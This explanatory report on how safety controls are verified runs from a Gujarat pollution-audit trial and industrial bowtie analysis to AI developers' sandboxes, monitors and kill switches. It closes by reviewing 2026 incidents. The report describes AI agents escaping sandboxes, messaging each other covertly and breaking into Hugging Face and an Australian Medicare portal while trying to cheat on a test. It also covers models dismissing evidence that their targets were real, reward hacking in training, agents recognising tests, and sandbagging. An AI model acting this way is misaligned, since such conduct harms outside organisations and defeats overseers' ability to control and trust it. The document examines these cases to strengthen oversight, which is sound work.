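Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants were false passes, meaning that the auditor reported a level within the limit but the recheck found a level above it. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

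Advance notice of audits cannot explain most of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers were, so some may have run their filters properly only on audit days. But plants under the new system also knew the auditor's dates, and their false passes still fell by 80%. Running the filters properly on audit days also would not make readings cluster just under the limit.

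Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied. The difference was therefore due to the firms' incentives rather than to which firms took part.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The margin of error runs from almost zero to about 0.4. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 if their readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

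Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Accurate reports probably changed what plants did only where they were likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

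### Why an auditor writes a false pass

Duflo and colleagues attribute the false passes under the old system to auditors' incentives. A plant that can choose its auditor will prefer one who reports good news, so a reputation for leniency brings in work. If the plant and the auditor already know what the report will say, taking measurements wastes money, and auditors can compete on price by skipping them. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average for an audit, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost around $800. False passes occurred even though the rules required auditors to be qualified, barred them from auditing one plant for more than three years in a row, and made false reports grounds for losing their licence.

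The four changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor can simply keep the higher fee or share it with the plant. Even with rechecks, auditors who are not randomly assigned still need to please the plant to be hired again. Randomly assigned auditors cannot afford the measurements without a realistic fee. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

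A simple model shows what rechecks have to achieve. Let *s* be what an auditor saves by inventing a reading, *p* the chance of a recheck and *L* what the auditor loses if caught. Ignoring bribes and conscience, an honest reading pays only if

*p* × *L* > *s*

Proper measurement cost about $520 more per audit than the old practice. With a 20% chance of a recheck, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $2,600, or nearly three audit fees, to make the old practice unprofitable. The bonus put only $350 per audit at stake, which is less than the saving, so auditors probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

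This reasoning extends to any checker that the inspected party pays, including the independent verifiers of offshore platforms and the outside auditors of AI companies. Within a company, a site manager who chooses the auditor, pays for the audit from the site's budget and comments on the auditor's promotion has much the same power as a textile factory owner in Gujarat. An audit committee could instead assign the auditors, pay them centrally and have a second team repeat one audit in five.

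### What changes when the hazard is an explosion

Rechecks are less likely to catch false records when failures are rare. In Gujarat, more than 40% of the rechecked readings under the old system were over the limit, so an auditor who regularly invented passes would soon be caught. But if a technician does 100 valve tests a year and records the two failures as passes, a recheck of 20 random tests has a 64% chance of missing both (about 0.8 × 0.8). The company would have to recheck more tests or make the consequences of a false record more serious. A single failed recheck is also weaker evidence of dishonesty for a valve than for a chimney, because a valve can fail between the test and the recheck.

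A recheck can also miss a fault that was present at the first test. A chimney emits roughly the same smoke whether or not someone measured it last week, but testing a valve can loosen it, so a valve that sticks on the first test may pass the recheck. The company would then never learn that the valve had stuck after a year untouched. To avoid this, outside testers should sometimes go first, on the day the site's own test is due.

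Some questions about controls, such as whether a shutdown valve would survive a fire, cannot be answered by taking a reading, as pollution levels can. Two engineers who review the valve's fire protection may honestly disagree, and paying them according to how closely they agree would encourage them to copy each other.

Some of the hospital findings apply better than others to a gas plant. Following up what staff report is probably at least as important there as on a ward, since a technician who reports a faulty alarm and hears nothing may not report the next one. The advice to solve easy problems first is riskier, because the easy problems at a gas plant are often loose handrails and poor lighting. Fixing many of them could raise the staff's opinion of safety while the relief valve stays rusted shut. Nurses and visiting executives can also see most of the problems that worry nurses, such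 as two people squeezed into a small room, but nobody can tell whether a relief valve will open by looking at it.

Companies could run a randomised trial of control verification that counts failed controls instead of accidents. If 5% of controls are out of order and better checks would halve that, researchers would need to test about 900 controls in each group. But faults tend to cluster by site. Even with a correlation of only 0.05 between controls at the same site, a trial that tests 50 controls per site would need about 60 sites in each group. A company with 20 sites could not run it alone, but several companies could by pooling their sites. The testers would have to come from outside, arrive unannounced and not know which sites had the new system.

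## Control checks for AI developers: proposals, company policies and laws

Companies that develop advanced AI also rely on controls that their executives seldom see. Some of their systems are agents, AI models that choose and carry out actions on computers by themselves, and the most capable agents can break into other people's systems. Developers therefore train and test agents in sandboxes, computing environments with no route to the outside world. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives that incident as the reason not to rely on sandboxing alone, and describes several layers of protection that can each compensate if another fails.

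An AI agent that shut down a hospital network could cause great damage in one rare event, so it counts as a major hazard. It is less clear that the methods for checking a relief valve will work for a sandbox.

### A bowtie for an agent under test

Suppose that a developer's testers, network engineers and security staff draw a bowtie together. They describe the hazard as "several hundred copies of a model that can find and exploit security holes, running code on our computers for days at a time", because "an AI model" is too vague. The unwanted event is that an agent under test acts on outside systems without authorisation. The worst credible consequences are that it steals data, disrupts a service that people depend on, or leaves software running where the developer cannot stop it.

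The team might list three causes:

- The agent can score better by cheating, and looks for the answers on the internet.
- The test tells the agent to attack a practice target, but the address in the instructions belongs to a real company.
- The agent reads a file in which an attacker has planted instructions.

Failures of a control, such as the broken level alarm at the petrol terminal, do not belong among the causes. Someone will probably still suggest one, such as "the firewall has a gap" or "an engineer leaves the connection open".

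| Control | Detects | Decides | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Network equipment receives a request to connect | A fixed list of permitted addresses | Equipment blocks the connection |
| Limited credentials | A system receives the agent's password or key | The permissions attached to that key | The system refuses access |
| Monitoring with shutdown | Software examines the agent's reasoning and actions | Staff on call | A central system cuts off the model's output |

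Monitoring and shutdown share a row because neither stops anything alone. A monitor without a shutdown is a level sensor without a valve.

A valid control must be effective, independent and auditable, and each row has a weakness. Limited credentials work against an agent that tries to log in, but not against one that exploits a flaw in a public website without a password. Network isolation and credentials are not independent if one server holds both the list of permitted addresses and the keys, because an agent that takes over the server defeats both. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network controls so that one compromised part does not by itself open a route to the internet.

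Monitoring with shutdown appears on both sides of the diagram because it can stop an agent before or after it reaches an outside system. But it is still one control, so if it fails to detect the escape, it may well fail to detect what follows. Even a successful shutdown does not remove software that the agent has already left elsewhere. The right-hand side therefore also needs somebody who can quickly contact the affected organisation and help it clean up.

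### Policies, evaluations and training

A safety policy, like the written filling procedure at the petrol terminal, is not a control, because a rule such as "No agent may touch live systems" does not stop an agent from connecting to them.

A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, is not a control either, because it measures the hazard without reducing it, much as a gauge measures the pressure in a gas vessel. The result shows how strong the controls need to be. After an evaluation, OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, so it required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

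Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, is harder to place on the bowtie. OpenAI treats it as a safeguard equal to monitoring and security, and it could act directly on the first cause by making an agent less likely to attempt an escape. But a control needs a stated level of performance that can be audited, and a team cannot yet state and audit how often a trained model will refuse to cheat. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research and therefore depends heavily on sandboxing. Alignment fits best as something that reduces how often the other controls have to work.

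### One performance requirement

OpenAI has published some figures that resemble performance requirements. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes its shutdown system, says that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If everyone meets the targets, a serious escape would end within a little over an hour of being detected.

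It is unclear whether an hour is fast enough. At the petrol terminal, engineers could work out how quickly the valve had to close from how fast the tank filled. Nobody has an equivalent figure for an agent, and the next model may work faster. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An hour would have been fast enough in that case, but the replay used an attack that the company had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle the next one.

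With the headings used for the tank's automatic trip, an entry for this control might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Heading | Monitoring with shutdown |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure |
| Objective | Stop an agent that has left its sandbox before it acts on an outside system |
| Performance requirement | The agent produces no output later than 30 minutes after its first forbidden connection attempt. The control fails in no more than 5 escapes in 100 |
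| Supporting measures | Trained staff on call day and night; logs that the agent cannot alter |
| Verification | Once a day, testers from outside the monitoring team stage an escape in a running job without warning, and time the response |
| Target | Staff stop every staged escape in time |
| Trigger | No test runs while its monitoring is down; all tests with tools pause if more than 4 staged escapes in a month run over time |

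The time is measured from the agent's act until the output stops. If it were measured from the alert, an escape that the monitoring missed would not count as a failure. Detection worked but the control as a whole failed in an incident reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. In September 2026 a reviewer acknowledged an alert about a model that had got around its internet restrictions, but the run did not stop automatically and staff shut it down about two and a half hours later.

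AI developers can run daily drills more easily than a refinery can test its controls by filling a tank to the rim. Over two months, sixty daily drills without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, while eight weekly drills without a failure would show only that it is below about 31%. These figures apply only to the kinds of escape that testers thought to stage.

OpenAI has its strongest models try to reach the internet and break out of their isolation, which may reveal routes that people would miss. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the company has not disclosed any independent test results for its shutdown system, how often the system has stopped a job, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

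### What carries over

Much of the method transfers easily. A sandbox, like a shearer, can have a named owner. OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity they cannot clear in 30 minutes, which is an escalation trigger of the kind that Grosvenor's managers lacked when gas levels rose. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. If the shutdown system goes down, models stop producing output, much as some valves close when they lose power.

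Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI development with the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants, on which both have worked for decades. They set out eight steps, in which engineers first describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these cover all the hazards. The engineers then specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and assemble the whole argument for its safety.

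According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents to modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not cover the hazard, never from a failure to build what the engineers specified. In the two 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer could pass every drill in the table above and still suffer an escape by a route that nobody had put on the bowtie.

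They also found that the company and national AI frameworks they examined did not mention techniques such as defence in depth or guards, which are simple, well-tested components that check a complicated one while it runs. This criticism is now partly out of date, because OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth. Another of their concerns is that developers of general-purpose models cannot analyse hazards properly without knowing where customers will use the model. Hazards are easier to analyse for an agent under test, because the developer owns the computers, chooses the tools and writes the tasks. The bowtie is probably more useful there than for a released model with millions of users.

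### What does not carry over yet

Norwegian offshore operators have 21 years of test results showing how often most of their safety equipment fails. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey by 29 researchers, calls the evidence on how well AI controls work "severely limited". Many of these controls are new, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions.

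More testing will not fully solve this, because an AI agent, unlike petrol, can search for weaknesses. If a sandbox blocks 999 of 1,000 routes out, a random event would find the gap one time in 1,000, but an agent with time to try every route would always find it. A failure rate measured with last year's model may therefore not hold for this year's. Security engineers choose the most capable attacker that the system must withstand, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a design basis threat. For a sandbox, this would have to be a model at least as capable as the one inside it.

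If an analyst fills the gaps with experts' guesses and runs a simulation, the result will look more certain than it is. Suppose a bowtie has six causes, and experts think each has a 3% chance of getting past its controls, give or take 2 percentage points. The total is about 18%. If the experts' errors are independent, they partly cancel out and the range is only about 13% to 23% (2 × √6 ≈ 4.9). If the experts are all too optimistic or too pessimistic, which is likely when they read the same papers, the range is 6% to 30%. The simulation doesn't show which assumption is right, but it can show which guess affects the result most.

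**Controls that are trained models.** The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and more elaborate investigating agents can read the whole record before people decide what to do. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, because these defences will improve as the models do.

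Bloomfield and Rushby are much more doubtful. Engineers do not understand in detail how a trained model works, so they have to test it from outside, which gives very low confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby compare reducing a model's risks by adjusting the model itself to a fox guarding the henhouse. Where checking an action is simpler than producing it, they would instead put a well-understood guard around the model. The list of permitted addresses is a guard of this kind. Judging whether an agent's reasoning is deceptive is not simple, however, and a trained monitor may be the only option there. It seems sensible to let trained models raise alarms, but to have a fixed rule that blocks the connection even when they raise none.

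**Shared causes.** A monitor and an agent from the same company may have learned from similar data and have the same blind spots. If two controls each fail on 5% of demands, and half of each control's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together on about one demand in 40. That is ten times as often as if their failures were independent. Nobody knows the true share for two AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a different kind of component improves reliability, but that the improvement is very hard to quantify.

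Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its models and monitoring software also change, and each change can make earlier test results obsolete. By contrast, a valve at a gas plant is usually unchanged two months after it passes a test. An AI developer has to decide which changes mean a control needs retesting, and putting a new model in the sandbox probably should be one of them.

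Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Suppose an agent misbehaves on one task in 100, but only when it does not recognise that it is being tested. A thousand tests would almost certainly expose the agent if it recognised none of them. If it recognises 90% of them, only the other 100 can expose it, and it has about a 37% chance of passing them all.

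Unannounced rechecks like those in Gujarat would not be enough, because an AI agent may recognise a test from the content of the task. Testers can avoid part of the problem by ordering the agent to break out of its sandbox and seeing whether it can, which tests the sandbox instead of the agent's intentions. But this works only if the agent tries its hardest, because an agent that held back would make a weak sandbox look strong.

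### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) on their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It says matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

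Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. The UK nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. In industries like this, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases instead consist of an argument, made just before release, that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

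OpenAI's proposal meets some of this criticism because it covers training as well as release. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm what they have already decided. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk is the purpose of a proper safety case. The UK offshore industry's experience supports both sides, since written safety cases improved its approach to hazards but did not prevent the gaps that KP3's inspectors found.

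Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that anyone who doubts a step in the argument record the doubt, and that the team either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This would make rubber-stamping harder. For the agent bowtie, someone might write that the monitor has never been used on a model this capable. An executive would learn more from the list of accepted doubts alone than from most summaries.

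### What executives and boards receive

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives make the decisions and directors oversee them, but the two boards become involved at different points. The table is based on Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI's account of November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards |
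| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | Company leadership, which can reject the recommendation |
| What the board does | Receives the decision, the report and the internal criticism; sometimes has to approve | Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions |

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3 of its policy, in February 2026, and publishes one every three to six months. Each must describe the threats, the evidence about each model, the protections in place and how effective they are, and any notable departure from what the last report described. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, receive the internal criticism along with the report, an arrangement that few of the boards in the accident inquiries had.

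Even so, a worsening control could take a long time to show up in a report. Each report covers the position on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change that just misses one report may not be published for about seven months. Anthropic also promises analyses between reports when a model is more capable or more dangerous, but not when a control fails. It doesn't promise the figures that a director of the coal company would want, such as how many checks on critical controls were due, how many were completed and how many found a failure.

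Employees are another source of information for the board. At least 200 of them see the full Risk Report, and any of them may know that a statement about monitoring is wrong. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. These arrangements matter because one person, the officer, interprets the policy, oversees it and approves decisions under it.

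Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report when the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's own models add little danger because other developers already pose similar risks. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every company compares itself with the others, total risk can rise without anyone noticing, so it makes sense to require a vote in these cases. But if the chief executive and the officer judge how heavily the decision relies on that argument, they also decide whether the board votes.

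OpenAI's board committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. The company says the Safety Advisory Group and the committee "may" review decisions about whether its protections are sufficient. A director on that committee should want a fixed list of decisions that must be brought to it. OpenAI also plans to revise the Preparedness Framework, which it says no longer covers enough of the risk that arises during training.

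In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Google DeepMind has also included safety cases in its framework, according to Feakins and colleagues.

Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that many of these frameworks set their thresholds by what a model can do without tying them to a particular accident. This makes the protections hard to justify or adjust. The frameworks also focus less on affordances, meaning what a particular set-up allows a model to do. In the agent bowtie, the affordances are the internet connection, the keys and the tools. A board that hears only that a model has reached a "critical" level knows about the hazard but has no information about the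 sandbox.

### Checks from outside

Anthropic promises a full external review of a report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version leaves out important information. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the threshold for such models very high. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so the board may read the report before the review.

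These rules are stricter than those for auditors under the old system in Gujarat. But the reviewers examine the reasoning in a document, and the rules don't require them to stage an escape. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but says this review will not examine substantive outcomes. The Baker Panel criticised BP's audits for a similar limit. An outside check closer to the Gujarat trial would let testers stage their own escapes on days they choose, and the company would neither choose nor pay the testers.

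Developers have legal duties alongside their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used inside the company, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An agent under test would be covered, if at all, as a model used inside the company. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate documents because its scaling policy defines catastrophic risk differently.

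Both companies want more outside control in principle. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability, and promises to support state laws in the meantime (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Requirements based only on capability would have the weakness that Ziosi and colleagues describe, because they would show which models are dangerous but not whether anyone has tested the controls.

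Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The oil industry's standard for process safety indicators left companies to define the most revealing tiers themselves. An AI standard could avoid this if it gave every developer the same definition of a failed control test and someone other than the developers wrote it.

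## AI incidents of 2026: how developers learned that controls had failed

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported more than one case in 2026 of AI agents breaking into other people's computers, including the agents that escaped at OpenAI in July. Each time, the company had relied on a control that was not working. The cases show how developers discover such failures, how long it takes, and which check would have revealed the failure sooner.

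About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Another OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, broke into a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. Anthropic's Claude models got into real systems during hacking exercises in four incidents. The dates below come from the companies and, for the Medicare incident, mainly from government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

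| Incident | When the control failed | When the company learned of it | Who found it | What then changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Agents reached the internet by 26 May and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | OpenAI shut down the main model, removed the service that the agents had exploited and extended its monitoring to research runs |
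| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August; it told the Australian government on 10 September | OpenAI, in a review after the Hugging Face attack | The government set up a taskforce, and a minister asked for the data to move to a better-protected site |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | January, and from April | Late July for three incidents, August for the January one | Anthropic, in searches of its own records | Anthropic's testing partners must check that a sandbox is sealed; software blocks escape attempts as they happen |

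Hugging Face's discovery led to most of the others. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during its own review of past runs. Anthropic found the January incident only while gathering records for METR to examine.

In a letter published by his House office, US congressman Casar told Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months, supports his point.

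### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

All three controls on the agent bowtie (network isolation, limited credentials, and monitoring with shutdown) were weaker at OpenAI than they looked. The sandboxes for the hacking tests had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software from an internal service that could reach the internet. Until early July, many agents shared one credential for that service. OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning mainly in coding work rather than in research runs. For these tests, it had also switched off the safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

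OpenAI lists a series of warnings in its technical report of August 2026. In May, agents were leaving each other messages on the service. An internal team noticed this, along with some forbidden internet access, around the time of the 26 May escape. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

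The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight, the agents were on the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although responders had recognised it on 27 June. In the accident inquiries' terms, people measured this warning but did not report it to those leaders.

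Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. The June alert probably looked less alarming to people who handle alerts all day than it does now. But the finding of 5 July was a clear signal, because agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A director could fairly ask what evidence the person approving the restart had that the agents could no longer get out.

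A simple retest would not have shown whether the rebuilt service was secure. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July, so a tester who repeated them would have recorded a pass. A more useful test, before launching tens of thousands of agents, would have been to have the most capable model spend a day or two trying to break out through the service on a network with no outside connection.

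OpenAI could also have checked the test. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that ran out of legitimate approaches looked for other ways, so removing the impossible tasks would have made escape attempts rarer.

One of OpenAI's alerts did work, but it came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity in its research systems, which agents were now attacking too. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI might therefore have traced the attack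 without Hugging Face's announcement.

### Four weeks before telling Australia

The agent in the Medicare case needed internet access for its research, and it ran without the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI seems to have been relying mainly on the agent to stop when it was blocked. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks were clearly telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

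OpenAI found the case by searching old records, but that review covered billions of runs and came almost two months after the event. An automated search for runs in which an agent got into a website that had refused it access might have found the case within days.

Contacting the affected organisation is a control on the right-hand side of the agent bowtie, and here it was slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. It used an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials heard nine days after the email arrived, so the government's reporting was slow too.

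OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that its system had a security weakness, so for about five weeks OpenAI knew of a flaw that other attackers could have found. A provisional warning in August would have had little downside. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports OpenAI has since admitted that its initial responses "fell short".

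### An internet connection that should have been closed

The Claude models could reach the internet without breaking out of the sandbox, because an outside partner had built the tests and a mistake in its set-up left the connection open. The models had been told they had no access. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Trying to load an outside web page from inside the sandbox before each test would have revealed the fault in seconds.

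Anthropic had worked on security that spring and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. These evaluations were like the equipment at Atlantic LNG that nobody had labelled as safety-critical, which had no inspection date and so could never become overdue.

For most evaluations, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 records. A random review of one record in 100 would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a review of one in ten a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

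The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar gap at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the software that stops the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats. A dashboard could have shown the filter as installed, and someone would have had to send a forbidden test request from a contractor's account to discover the gap.

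Google had a comparable case in May 2026, when a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item on the Medicare break-in. The article calls this the first known incident of its kind. Anthropic's January incident happened earlier, but nobody knew about it until August.

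### When the first explanation is wrong

Executives may learn of a failure promptly but be told the wrong cause. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that they were not in a simulation, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

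The company tested this on the record of its Mythos 5 model, which had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the record, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The difference affects the remedy. Closing the connection would have prevented these incidents, as Anthropic says, but it would not correct a model that continues when it has reason to think its targets are real.

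Anthropic also checked whether its new monitoring would have caught the incidents. The software that blocks actions as they happen caught them reliably. A separate monitor, which examines the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to help analyse the agents' records, and found that it often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically. A monitor that relies on an agent's own records is like an auditor who interviews only the site manager, so it also needs evidence that the agent did not write, such as the network's connection log.

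### What outside reviewers could see

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 agent records and a copy of the main message board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack, and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

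They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, both of which a board would want to know about.

The agreed review period began on 26 June, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the records they saw date from 7 July or later, so they had almost no evidence about the days when staff decided to let the test continue.

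OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The reviewers say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their findings.

Wijk and colleagues still had enough access to disagree with OpenAI about why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The reviewers think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents were concerned that a scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, but as far as the reviewers know, OpenAI did not use such a check.

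Anthropic has given METR different terms for different reviews:

- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions.
- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so.
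- For the four break-ins, Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to records from outside the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

The agreement on the break-ins comes closest to what METR wants. METR thinks outside experts should also be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

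### Checks that changed a decision

Findings from some internal checks reached people who acted on them. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company threw away three days of training and changed the exercises that had taught the model to do this.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the exercises for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

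Both decisions caused delays, and Anthropic made them months before the break-ins became public, so publicity cannot explain them. But the only account of them is Anthropic's own, published a month after it disclosed the break-ins. In it, Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about exercises as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in training for too long.

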